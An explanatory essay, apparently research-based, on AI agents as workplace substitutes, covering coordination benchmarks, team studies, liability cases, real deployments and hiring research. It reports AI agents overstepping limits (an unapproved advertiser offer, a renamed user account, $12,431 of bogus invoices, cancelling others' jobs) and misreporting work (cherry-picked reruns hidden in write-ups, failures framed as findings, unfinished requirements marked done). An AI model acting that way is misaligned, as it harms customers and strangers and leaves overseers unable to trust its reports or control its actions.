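Models are learning faster under these conditions. On 18 tasks where different models' first attempts were about equally good, the improvement over two hours grew roughly eightfold from GPT-5-Codex in September 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The estimated doubling time is about three months. Part of this growth may come from newer models using extra time better, which isn't quite the same as learning. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra also did well at picking up unfamiliar puzzles, solving them in fewer actions than the human baseline.

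The test most like a job is *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), which has 120 sequences of five assignments, written by professionals and covering 89 roles. An agent must satisfy every requirement of one assignment to reach the next. In one sequence, a chip team wants to keep using an old processor design. The agent lists the bugs that later versions have fixed, then uses its list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, get security approval and write a notice to customers. Other sequences depend on remembering a user's preferences or a professional convention.

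The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed 23.3% of the sequences, with one chance to revise after a failure. These scores understate its ability to pass individual assignments, because failing the first assignment in a sequence also counts as failing the other four. A worker with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment would be credited with about 45% of them and complete 24% of the sequences. The overall score also combines ability with learning, so it doesn't measure how much the agent's experience helped. Running the later assignments with the necessary files but no memory of the earlier work would measure this, and the benchmark allows an agent to start at any point.

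### Quality against weeks in post

An employer choosing between an AI and a new hire needs to know how good each would be in the first week and how quickly each would improve. A chart of work quality against weeks on the job can show both, since the curve starts at the level the worker brings to the job and rises as they learn there. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) already plots such curves for models playing unfamiliar games. For the analyst's job, quality could be the share of each week's work that the manager accepts without changes.

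In an invented example, the AI starts at 70% and improves towards 75%, while the new hire starts at 40% and improves towards 90%. Each closes half the remaining distance every seven weeks. The new hire overtakes the AI after about 11 weeks, so the length of a trial can determine which one looks better.

| Weeks in post | AI | New hire |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 40% |
| 4 | 72% | 56% |
| 11 | 73% | 73% |
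| 26 | 75% | 86% |
| 52 | 75% | 90% |

The new hire catches up with the AI after 11 weeks. Because of the slow start, the hire's total accepted work doesn't catch up until about week 28. Over the year, the hire averages 80% and the AI 74%. A manager would choose the AI after a one-month trial but the person after a year. One-shot tests such as GDPval measure only the AI's starting level.

The AI's line could also rise for reasons other than learning, such as the manager writing better briefs or the work getting easier after the busy season. Asawa and colleagues' method accounts for both. Each week, a fresh copy of the same AI, with no notes or history, would do the same work from the same briefs, and the gap between the two copies' results would be the effect of experience. *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) similarly compares agents that work through 100 subtasks in order with agents that take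 each one separately. For a job, it would also help to change something halfway through, such as a return code, and count the weeks until the AI stopped using the old one.

Patel's argument is weaker if the starting level keeps rising quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November, and an upgrade improves every copy at once. If a new model in week 26 added 20 points, the AI in the example would jump to 95% and overtake the hire again. An AI's notes can also go to ten other copies the same day, whereas much of what a person knows about a job is lost when they leave. For this reason, Patel himself expects AI that learns on the job to be enormously valuable.

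How much an upgrade helps depends on why the AI had levelled off at 75%. If its analysis was weak, a better model would probably fix that. If it kept missing things that only people at the furniture company know, a better model would help only if it was better at learning and remembering them.

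## Coordination and accountability

The analyst learned about the new return code by messaging the warehouse, and also spent much of the rest of the week dealing with other people. One-shot tests leave out this work, as well as what happens when a colleague has already spent money based on a wrong forecast and someone has to take responsibility for the mistake.

### A software company staffed by AI

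*TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024), an early test of coordination, simulates a whole software start-up with its own code store, shared documents, project tracker and chat system. An AI model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, plays the colleagues, each with a name, a role and a list of responsibilities. The agent under test attempts 175 tasks in areas such as programming, project management, finance and human resources, and for some of them it has to get information from a colleague over chat.

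Each task has several checkpoints worth different numbers of points. In one finance task, the last checkpoint requires the agent to contact the right finance director about some ambiguous questions. Programs check most of the results, and an AI judge handles the rest. The score for a task is

0.5 × (points earned / points available) + 0.5 × (1 if the agent passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0)

An agent that earns four points out of five therefore scores 40%, not 80%.

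In 2025 the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, fully completed 30.3% of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3%. The scoring formula implies that it earned about 48% of the available points on average. Models did worse on administrative and financial tasks than on programming, although people would usually find the programming harder.

Some of the failures were social. One agent asked a colleague, Alex, whom it should introduce itself to next. Alex recommended Chen Xinyi on the frontend team, but the agent considered the task finished without contacting her. Another agent couldn't find the person it was supposed to ask, so it changed a different user's name to that person's name.

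These results are out of date because the models were far weaker than today's. The test was also fairly undemanding, since the tasks had clear goals and the colleagues mostly supplied information. Xu and colleagues had no human scores for comparison and warned against using their results to predict whether whole jobs will be automated.

### Colleagues with goals of their own

Newer simulated firms are more demanding. In *ORGWorld* (Wong, 2026), an agent has to get through a nine-hour workday in a company with nine business systems, a handbook and 15 simulated colleagues. It has routine duties and a project that involves several departments. The agent can't do some parts of the project itself, so it has to ask colleagues for them in time and keep track of the answers while new events arrive. A day counts as solved only if the agent meets every responsibility and does nothing prohibited.

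Claude Fable 5.2 solved 69.6% of the 56 workdays and Gemini 4 Carbon solved 55.4%, but 13 of the 18 models solved fewer than 20%. An agent that solves 69.6% of workdays would get through a five-day week without a lapse about one time in six, though few people would manage a perfect week by this standard either.

*CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) keeps the work itself easy and makes dealing with coworkers the difficult part. An agent spends a day in one of 60 occupations, using email, chat and a calendar. Its coworkers are AI models with their own goals and authority, and they may press it for something or refuse to help. Of the benchmark's 566 checks, 28.6% are for things the agent must *not* do.

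In one task, the agent is a TV programming director, and a network broadcast has displaced a local show. The agent has to update the listings and tell the right departments. It also has to deal with an advertiser who had booked time in the show, but it may not offer a replacement slot until the sales manager agrees in writing. GPT-6.2 Astra passed every check on one of three attempts. On the other two, it emailed the advertiser an offer without approval, and in one of those it tried to withdraw the offer after the advertiser had already read it.

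Agents passed 92.8% of the checks that were technically difficult, 69.7% of those whose difficulty came from the organisation, and 61.3% of the organisational checks that called for discretion and fairness. Astra, the best agent, solved 84% of the tasks at least once in three attempts, but only 50% in all three.

The low score for discretion looks less like a weakness of AI when compared with people's scores. Barres and colleagues had 54 professionals do the same workdays, and the average agent beat them on everything except discretion, where it did no better. If anything, the choice of tasks put the AI at a disadvantage, because the researchers accepted only those that at least one of four leading models had failed. But the professionals were also new to these invented firms, and someone who had worked there for eight months would be more likely to know whose approval they needed.

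Discretion may also improve more slowly than other abilities. Giving the models more time to reason reduced failures to act by 30%, but failures to hold back by only 10%. Across models, a general index of AI capability correlated at 0.30 with keeping confidences and at 0.87 with performance on all the other checks. An employer therefore can't assume that a more capable model will be much better at keeping a secret.

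### Asking the right person isn't enough

Software development offers a way to separate coordination from the work itself. *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) reports a test of 101 programming assignments in a simulated company with 26 colleagues. The agent starts with a handover note averaging just over 200 words (Cornelißen, 2026, *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team*). It has to collect the remaining requirements from old records and about six colleagues, some of whom may contradict the documents, and then write the code.

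The two best models passed about 63% of the tests of new behaviour but completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the person responsible but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. When someone put off answering, agents often failed to ask again.

Coding agents fail at asking their team questions, as Cornelißen's title indicates, but that is only part of the problem. When the researchers gave two models all the requirements at the start, the models passed about 16 percentage points more of the tests but completed no more assignments. The need to coordinate therefore reduced their partial progress considerably, but they failed to finish because they left parts of the work undone even when they knew what was needed.

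A remote worker also has to follow up when a colleague finds a mistake. *Synthetic Computers at Scale for Long-Horizon Productivity Simulation* (2026) describes an agent that played a financial adviser for 20 simulated working days. On day 17 a colleague sent corrections to a stress test, and the agent never applied them. It also sent ten blank messages in the last week. The agent still scored 71.5% overall, but the colleague would have had to check whether anyone had made the corrections.

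### When agents work in teams

A firm that replaces several people with AI will have several agents, and even one AI worker may be a group of agents. Two studies from 2026 suggest that agents that behave well alone can do worse together.

In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked agents to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 per patient. It couldn't do both, so the agents had to choose between missing too many cases and overspending. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis, so catching 95% of them would bring the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient.

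In some runs, a single agent did the whole job. In others, a project manager divided it among eight programmers, and all nine agents used the same model. With Claude Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the team's programs than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and 4.7 but small for two weaker models. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A model's behaviour alone, or in one kind of team, is therefore a poor predictor of its behaviour in another kind of team.

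Srinivasan and colleagues trace much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the finished program on real data. When an agent in a team noticed that the program was missing patients, it was less likely to fix the fault and more likely to explain it away or treat it as somebody else's problem. Across all five models, single agents had a 24-point advantage over teams, which shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it. This statistical link does not prove the cause, and it was much weaker for the news task.

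Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. In the most reliable remedy, the manager wrote down what a safe system had to do, and one programmer was made responsible for the safety of the whole system, with permission to change anybody's code. Companies do much the same with people. However, the study covers only Anthropic's models, and the basic team was unusually isolated because its programmers couldn't message each other.

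The agents in that study at least shared a goal. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared agents that each served a different person with one agent that served everybody. In its 77 scenarios, people had to share something, such as a computing budget, a clinic's calendar or a group food order.

| Shared resource | What the score measures | One agent for everyone | One agent each, able to talk |
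|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Queue for merging code | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| Clinic, with each patient's facts spread over several calls | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% |

These figures are for Claude Opus 5, and the other models showed gaps in the same direction. The reasons for the gaps varied. With the computing budget, agents became passive as groups grew. The share of GPT-5.6 Sol agents that ever did anything fell from 82% in groups of four to 25% in groups of sixteen. Some GPT and Qwen agents also cancelled or shrank others' jobs without asking, four to seven times per run on average. Runs with this interference usually scored higher, so the group score would reward behaviour that real colleagues would resent.

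In the group orders, one person made a specific request, such as for only a side dish. Somebody nearly always passed it on to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases the message arrived after that agent had ordered. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73% of Opus 5's failed runs, while rerunning them without this change fixed 46%. Putting one agent in charge of the checkout made almost no difference, although a team lead had helped a lot with the computing budget.

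Neither study includes teams of people, who also lose time and information when they divide up work. The single agent also received everybody's requests directly, an advantage no human manager has. A few extra instructions, mainly not to brush off urgent patients, closed some of the gaps and raised Opus 5's team from 70.5% to 95.3% across all the clinic scenarios. But someone had to discover which instructions were missing. If the employer has to do that for each new kind of teamwork, the AI isn't quite a drop-in worker.

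### When the colleagues are people

Real colleagues may mind hearing from a machine, which these tests can't show because all the colleagues in them are simulated. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in August that many of the company's staff connect ChatGPT to Slack, their chat system (Willison, 2026). He said people at the company really dislike it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help, even with work they would gladly do if the coworker asked. He thinks this is because people care about their relationships and about helping each other, and don't want AI to come between them.

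An agent could therefore send the right question to the right person and still get a slow answer, or none. The warehouse supervisor may reply to the analyst within minutes partly because the analyst once helped with a stock count. A more capable model wouldn't necessarily get a reply as quickly.

This is one executive's impression of one company, though its staff are presumably more used to AI than most. The ChatGPT in the story was also making requests on behalf of a person who could have asked directly. People might react differently to an AI with its own position and duties, especially if it also helped them. A firm could test this by sending staff similar requests from an AI and from a new hire, then comparing how many people reply and how quickly.

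### Who answers for a mistake

If a human analyst's error harms a customer, the customer normally sues the company, because employers are generally liable for what staff do in the course of their work. Nobody can sue an AI, since it isn't a legal person, but the company that uses it remains liable. In 2024, for example, a Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable for incorrect information its chatbot gave a customer.

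In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the chatbot on the airline's website told Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, that customers could buy a ticket and claim the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. According to another page on the site, the airline didn't accept such claims after travel. Air Canada refused the refund and argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's statements. The Civil Resolution Tribunal of British Columbia replied that this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website and ordered it to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

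The tribunal handles small claims and its decisions don't bind other courts, but its reasoning is ordinary, since the airline would have owed the same if a human agent had given the wrong answer. Under a similar California law in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI can't argue in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

Suppliers may share the liability. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a job applicant claims that Workday's software, which employers use to screen candidates, discriminated against him. In 2024 a US federal judge let the case go ahead on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent. The ruling means that a firm selling AI workers can't assume only the employer will be sued, though it didn't decide whether any discrimination had occurred.

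Some professions also require a particular person to take responsibility. A lawyer who signs a document for a US federal court certifies that they have made reasonable enquiries into its contents. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a filing that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), the High Court in England warned that lawyers who submit fake citations could face contempt proceedings. Engineers in the US generally may put their seal only on plans that they prepared or directly supervised.

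Such rules require a person to sign but leave most of the work open to AI. They still require at least one lawyer or engineer, though possibly far fewer than before. They don't apply to the furniture company's analyst, who signs nothing and whose employer would pay for a serious error whether a person or an AI made it. But the analyst has a reason to be careful, because an error could lead to the loss of a bonus, a reference or the job. An AI has nothing comparable to lose, and the blame for its errors moves to whoever decided to rely on it.

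### Permissions and knowing when to stop

A manager can limit the damage by controlling what the AI may do without asking. A new analyst might be able to read the sales database but not change it, and might need approval before emailing customers. Software can enforce some of these limits. If the TV station's system had held back every email to an advertiser until the sales manager approved it, Astra's mistake would have been harmless, but the sales manager would have had more work.

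*BizAgentBench* (2026) tests whether agents respect such limits by scoring the goal separately from the rules about process and protection. Claude Opus 5 reached the goal without breaking any rule in 64% of its runs. It broke a rule in 2 of 50 runs, so it failed mostly by not reaching the goal. Weaker models broke rules more often, and one of the weakest did so in 83% of its runs.

Agents given very few limits have behaved less reassuringly. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), the testers gave seven models $300 each and an unlocked computer, and told them to make as much money as possible in 72 hours. Qwen 3.8 sent so many emails that its email providers blocked it. Instead of stopping, as a sensible employee would have, it switched to sending invoices and billed strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done. The testers cancelled the invoices, and none of the models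 earned anything. The instruction practically encouraged bad behaviour, and no employer would manage a new hire this way, but a worker who needs a human to forbid each bad idea in advance would be very hard to supervise.

### Reports that claim too much

Managers rely heavily on what staff tell them. If an analyst says a forecast is finished except for one doubtful figure, the manager can check that figure and move on. This works only if the analyst is honest and knows which figure is doubtful.

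*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of computing each to invent a better way of training models. Their results were compared with a method that human researchers had recently published and that neither model had seen. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's improvement, after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method didn't help at all.

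Both models' write-ups made their work look better than it was. When the models couldn't make progress, they repeated almost identical training runs. Scores vary randomly from run to run, so the best of several will look like an improvement even if the method does nothing. If the random variation has a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will score about 1.5 points above the average. The models' working notes show that both knew this would inflate their results. Fable 5 wrote that it was rerunning "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model being trained that happened to score well. Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out.

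The write-ups also described the methods in detail without making clear that they barely worked or that they borrowed from earlier research. Most individual statements were true, but a reader who checked each one might still have reached the wrong conclusion, and Epoch AI's researchers had to examine every result themselves.

Owen and Bye do not call this deliberate cheating, since the models may have been confused. The agents that wrote two papers for Kirgis and colleagues, by contrast, reported their results honestly. One possible reason is that Epoch AI's task had a score to beat, which the models could inflate. But jobs have targets too, and similar problems appear in ordinary programming. In Xuan's simulated company, 31% of the requirements that agents reported as complete failed their tests.

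### What a test can score

Some of these difficulties would disappear with a better model, while others depend on decisions by employers, colleagues or lawmakers.

| Part of the job | Can a test score it? | What could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the right person and following up | Yes, with simulated colleagues | Better models |
| Leaving decisions to whoever has the authority | Yes | Better models, or software that blocks the action |
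| Reporting honestly | Yes, if the testers know what really happened | Better models and training |
| Getting busy colleagues to help | Only with real people | Workplace habits, and how the firm introduces the AI |
| Having authority to offer a customer a discount | No | The employer |
| Signing an audit or a court filing | No | The law |
| Paying for damage | No | The law, contracts and insurance |

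A test could show that an AI deserves the authority to offer discounts, but only the employer can grant that authority. If the definition of a drop-in worker required personal accountability, improving the model would never be enough to meet it. A fairer test would give the AI the same authority as a person in that position and measure how well the AI used it. Researchers could then report separately which jobs also need a legally responsible human.

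The distinction isn't absolute, because capability influences the social facts. Employers will probably give more freedom to an AI with a good record, and legislators might eventually relax a rule about signatures, or tighten one after a scandal.

### When checking cancels the saving

Someone who answers for an AI's work will want to check it, and this can cost more than the work did. The cost of getting a report from an AI is roughly

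a + r × m + f × h

where a is the price of running the AI, r is the extra checking time compared with a human's report, m is the checker's hourly cost, f is the share of reports that somebody has to redo, and h is what it costs to have a person write the report.

Suppose the analyst spends four hours on a report and costs $50 an hour, so h is $200. The AI costs $10 per attempt, the manager who checks its work costs $100 an hour, and one report in five needs redoing.

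| Extra checking time | Cost with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|
| None | $50 | $150 |
| 30 minutes | $100 | $100 |
| 1 hour | $150 | $50 |
| 90 minutes | $200 | None |
| 2 hours | $250 | –$50 |

An hour and a half of the manager's time cancels the saving, even though the AI itself costs one-twentieth as much as the analyst. When checking takes an hour, halving that time saves $50 a report, compared with $30 from cutting the share of bad reports from 20% to 5%.

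Checking is quick when the manager can compare a total with the company's accounts. It is slow when faults are hidden, as with the bathroom picture that concealed a useless 3D model, or when the AI's reports on its own work are unreliable. If three of every ten items marked "done" are not done and nobody knows which, the manager has to check all ten. An AI that made as many mistakes but flagged the doubtful items would be much cheaper to employ.

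The manager could also stop checking reports once serious errors became rare enough. Suppose a serious error costs the company $20,000, and an hour-long check costs $100 and catches 80% of such errors. The check then saves money only if more than one report in 160 contains a serious error (100 / (0.8 × 20,000) = 0.625%).

To be 95% confident that the rate is this low, the manager would need to see about 480 weekly reports in a row without a serious error, which would take more than nine years. No manager waits that long before trusting a human analyst, because people have a much better idea of what to expect from other people. Evidence about an AI can accumulate faster, since thousands of firms can use copies of the same model and pool their records, but those records only partly apply to each new model.

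Where the law requires a signature, the person signing has to keep checking the work, however good the AI's track record is. The time each check takes limits how many people the AI can replace. If properly reviewing a set of engineering plans takes a quarter as long as drawing them up, one engineer can sign for the work of at most four engineers, even if the AI never makes a mistake.

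## Trials in real organisations

An employer can find out how much checking an AI's work would need, without relying on a public benchmark, by giving the AI some of last month's work and seeing whether anyone would use the result. In February 2026 Anson Ho, a senior researcher at Epoch AI, tried this with his own job.

### Three tasks from one researcher's job

Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) describes a test in which Ho chose three tasks that people at Epoch AI had done and that he expected to be hard for AI. He spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get an AI to do each one, and counted a result as a success only if he would use it himself.

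One task was to rebuild the website for an economic model of automation, where visitors can change more than forty settings and see what happens to the world economy. Ho gave Claude Code the research paper, the original site and a description of the graphs he wanted. Claude Code quickly produced a working site, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the real model's, and some features were missing, such as a mode for comparing two sets of assumptions.

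For another task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to write a newsletter article that Ho had already written, about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025. It had the survey data and could read earlier articles for style. The first draft had no graphs, left out some of the survey questions and made unsupported claims. Ho sent about forty comments over two rounds, as his colleagues do for him. Claude added the graphs but introduced new faults, and Ho decided it would be easier to start from scratch.

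The last task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to the newsletter platform Substack and to Epoch AI's website, a tedious job that takes Ho about two hours. Claude, working in his browser, could barely copy and paste the text. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, copied the main text to Substack but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

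| Task | Ho's chance of success by the end of 2026 | Ho's date for even odds |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild the website | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Write the article, with two rounds of comments | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publish the article | 10% | Mid-2028 |

Ho finds writing an article much easier than building the website, yet he expects AI to take longer to learn to write the article. He thinks developers will put more effort into coding, which pays better and is easier to grade.

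He based the website forecast partly on METR's time horizons, and expected AI to complete tasks of about a day by December. In November METR reported that models could complete about a week's work, so his 10% estimate now looks too low. The other two forecasts rest on less evidence, and he calls the one about writing "vibes-based".

The test was very small, with only three tasks and one judge, whose own job was at stake. Ho admits that people who use AI more heavily could have got better results, but he wanted to know how AI would do with the effort he could normally put in, which an employer would also want to know.

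Ho doesn't expect to lose his job when AI can do all three tasks. If Claude became better than his colleagues at preparing questions for their podcast, they would still have to ask good follow-up questions during the recording. He expects his work to move towards whatever AI still does badly, and thinks this could continue for several years after 2029. A test made of last year's tasks wouldn't include the new work.

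### Eleven tasks with a new hire's login

Epoch AI later turned Ho's experiment into a larger test, the Epoch Automation Reports. According to Epoch AI, six models attempted 11 tasks in October in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of research projects. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new hire would get. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

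*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a trial in which Epoch AI staff graded AI models' work against the standards they apply to each other. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would be happy to automate a task only if a model met 100% of its requirements.

If a colleague had handed in any of this work, it would have been rejected or sent back. The missing third also tends to be the hard part. For example, models could suggest promising research topics but had trouble turning them into experiments that would work. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set such a low limit on answer length that 22% of its runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was studying. Someone who trusted the report would have drawn a false conclusion, however many other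 requirements Astra had met.

When Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic, it packed in so much information that the chart was hard to read, even though it had plenty of examples of Epoch AI's style. A human designer produced a simple chart.

Hong and colleagues left a basic chart-making task out of the 11. Fable 5.1 could make an acceptable chart on its first attempt most of the time, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step in its daily work. That success rate was high enough, presumably because anyone can see at a glance when a simple chart is wrong. But an experiment with a badly chosen limit takes much longer to check.

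Removing tasks that AI can do lowers the score. If the chart task had stayed in with a score of 100%, and every task counted equally, the average would have been about 68% instead of 65%. If Epoch AI keeps replacing solved tasks with harder ones, the score could stay at 65% for years while AI takes over more of the work. Counting the regular tasks that staff have handed over to AI would be a better measure of this shift.

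Hong and colleagues think the high bar may explain why AI has had less economic effect than its benchmark scores suggest. On this account, a person has to find and fix every mistake until the AI gets a task 100% right, and then the firm hands the task over to it. The threshold is probably less sharp than that, since they also say that unfinished work can be useful, and Epoch AI's chart-making was worth automating before AI could do it perfectly.

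Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested those two new models and four others in November, and none met the standard for employees. According to Epoch AI, Fable 5.2 had just scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, beating the previous record of 169. So a model can lead on general benchmarks and still produce work that a small research group would send back.

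The standard is strict, however. Ho usually gets many comments on his own drafts, and a new employee's first attempt would often need changes too. Hong and colleagues' summary gives no score for new hires working under the same rules, and the result would look very different if new hires also averaged 65% on a first attempt without help. Epoch AI is also an unusual employer because it researches AI, so its results may not carry over to companies in other fields.

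### An AI shopkeeper

Tests that use real tasks still leave out what happens between those tasks. In Project Vend, an AI held a small job for months, and its mistakes carried over from one day to the next.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran a shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI safety, helped run the experiment and did the physical work. In *Project Vend*, Willison quotes the instructions, which told Claude to make a profit by stocking popular products and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. Claude could search the web, keep notes, set prices and talk to customers on Slack.

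Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire Claudius, which was good at finding suppliers of unusual products but bad at running a business. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online, Claudius said only that it would keep the request in mind. It gave discounts to almost anyone who asked. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes for a tiny fraction of their value, and that it lost money overall. For about a day it also wrote as if it were a person, and said it would deliver orders in a blazer and tie.

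In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave Claudius software to track customers and orders. Claudius also had to check prices and delivery times before promising anything. The business grew to include machines in New York and London. Anthropic reports that weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

People still had to supervise the shop. The Decoder notes that Claudius could still be manipulated and that it made legal errors. For example, it was ready to agree a price for onions to be delivered months later, until someone pointed out that the US has banned trading in onion futures since 1958.

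It's hard to tell why the business improved, since Anthropic changed the models, the tools, the rules and the number of machines over the same period. The old model with the new checklist might have done nearly as well. A shop's profit is also different from what an employer would save. To calculate that saving, Anthropic would have to include the cost of running the models and the time people spent filling shelves and redesigning Claudius's job.

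A human shopkeeper in a similar office would have been a useful comparison. The customers were AI company staff who enjoyed tricking the shopkeeper, so a person might have struggled too, though they probably wouldn't have sold tungsten at a loss for weeks. The amount of redesign suggests that Claudius was some way from being a drop-in worker, even once it made money.

### Klarna's customer service

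In February 2024 the payments company Klarna announced that an AI assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, two-thirds of its customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time agents. It also reported that the average time to deal with a problem had fallen from 11 minutes to under two, and that customers were as satisfied as they were with human agents.

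In May 2025 Klarna's chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again so that customers could always speak to a human. It kept its AI assistant, though many reports described the change as a failure of AI. That November Klarna said the assistant was doing the work of 853 agents and had saved $60 million.

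Both announcements can be true, because "the work of 700 agents" measures volume. Klarna could get that figure by dividing the number of conversations by the number one agent handles. An agent also deals with unusual cases, calms angry customers and tells the company when the same complaint keeps coming up, so the figure doesn't mean that the AI held 700 jobs.

Comparing the AI's average results with those of the remaining staff can also mislead, because the two get different customers. Suppose staff satisfy 95% of customers with simple questions and 70% of those with hard ones, while the AI satisfies only 90% and 50%. If the AI answers the simple questions and passes the hard ones to staff, it will satisfy 90% of its customers, while the staff will satisfy only 70% of theirs. A manager who looked only at those averages might replace the remaining staff with the AI.

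Random assignment avoids this problem. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), the economists Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel describe an experiment with 70,000 people who had applied for customer service jobs in the Philippines. The recruitment firm chose at random whether a person or an AI would interview each applicant, and human recruiters then decided whom to hire. Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer and 17% more likely to still be in the job after a month. Interviewing is only part of a recruiter's job, but the experiment shows that a firm can run a large, fair comparison on its own work and measure outcomes it cares about, such as retention, weeks later.

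### Agents at Anthropic

By 2026 some firms had enough agents to study how people worked with them. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) summarises a study that Anthropic published in October about its own staff. The researchers used personnel records, calendars, Slack messages, interview scorecards and data on what agents had done, and spoke to 17 employees.

By August, the agents that staff directed were working six hours for every hour a person worked. Over roughly the same period, the share of junior people among new technical hires fell from 27% to 9%. Neither figure measures replacement, though together they look a lot like it. An hour of agent time could produce a week's worth of code or nothing useful. The junior share can fall even if the number of juniors hired does not, since 27 juniors are 27% of 100 hires but 9% of 300.

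The study also found that agents spent 80% of an interactive session waiting for a person to answer. This suggests they were working more like very fast assistants to people who were struggling to keep up than like colleagues with jobs of their own. It is also a reason to log human help in any trial, because without a log, Anthropic's six hours of agent work could look like the output of six independent workers.

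### What research on hiring found

Employers had to predict job performance from small samples of work long before AI. A company hiring an analyst might give applicants a messy spreadsheet and an hour to find out why returns have risen. Psychologists call this a work-sample test. They measure its validity as the correlation between applicants' scores and their later job performance, where 0 means the scores don't predict performance and 1 means they predict it perfectly.

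In 1998 Frank Schmidt and John Hunter put the validity of work samples at 0.54, the highest of any method they reviewed. Paul Sackett, Charlene Zhang, Christopher Berry and Filip Lievens (2022) put it at 0.33 in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. That figure came from a 2005 review by Philip Roth, Philip Bobko and Lynn McFarland, who re-examined the underlying studies and found a correlation of 0.26, or 0.33 after allowing for the unreliability of performance ratings. Sackett and colleagues also lowered the figures for several other methods, such as intelligence tests, because earlier researchers had often over-adjusted for missing data. Firms only see how well people perform if they hire them, so the weakest applicants are missing from the data, which makes a test look less useful than it is. Structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same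 job-related questions, ranked highest in the new review, at 0.42.

A validity of 0.33 is useful but modest. Suppose a firm tests two randomly chosen applicants and hires the one with the higher score. If scores and performance follow a bell curve, the chance that it has picked the better worker is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

where r is the validity. For 0.33 this gives 61%, compared with 50% for tossing a coin. Even with the older figure of 0.54, it would be only 68%.

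These numbers come from comparing people with people, so they can't be applied directly to AI. They probably overstate how informative a test of AI is, because a good score is weaker evidence of untested abilities in an AI than in a person. However, an AI benchmark can include hundreds of tasks, while an applicant is tested for an hour, and the extra tasks make the score more precise. They don't make up for a part of the job that all the tasks leave out.

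People also behave differently when they know someone is testing them. In 1988 Sackett, Sheldon Zedeck and Larry Fogli compared how fast supermarket cashiers worked in a short test, when they were trying their best, with their normal speed as recorded by the tills. The two were only weakly related. Similarly, AI developers report results from the best scaffold and a generous budget, but an employer then uses the model with its default settings. Ho's half-hour attempts were closer to this ordinary use.

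Hiring research also offers a better description of what a good worker does. Psychologists commonly divide job performance into three parts:

- Task performance is doing the work in the job description, like the analyst's Monday report.
- Helpful conduct, or "organisational citizenship", is what people do for colleagues and the firm beyond that, such as helping with a stock count or warning another team about an error in its figures.
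- Harmful conduct, or "counterproductive work behaviour", includes stealing, bullying, hiding mistakes and not turning up.

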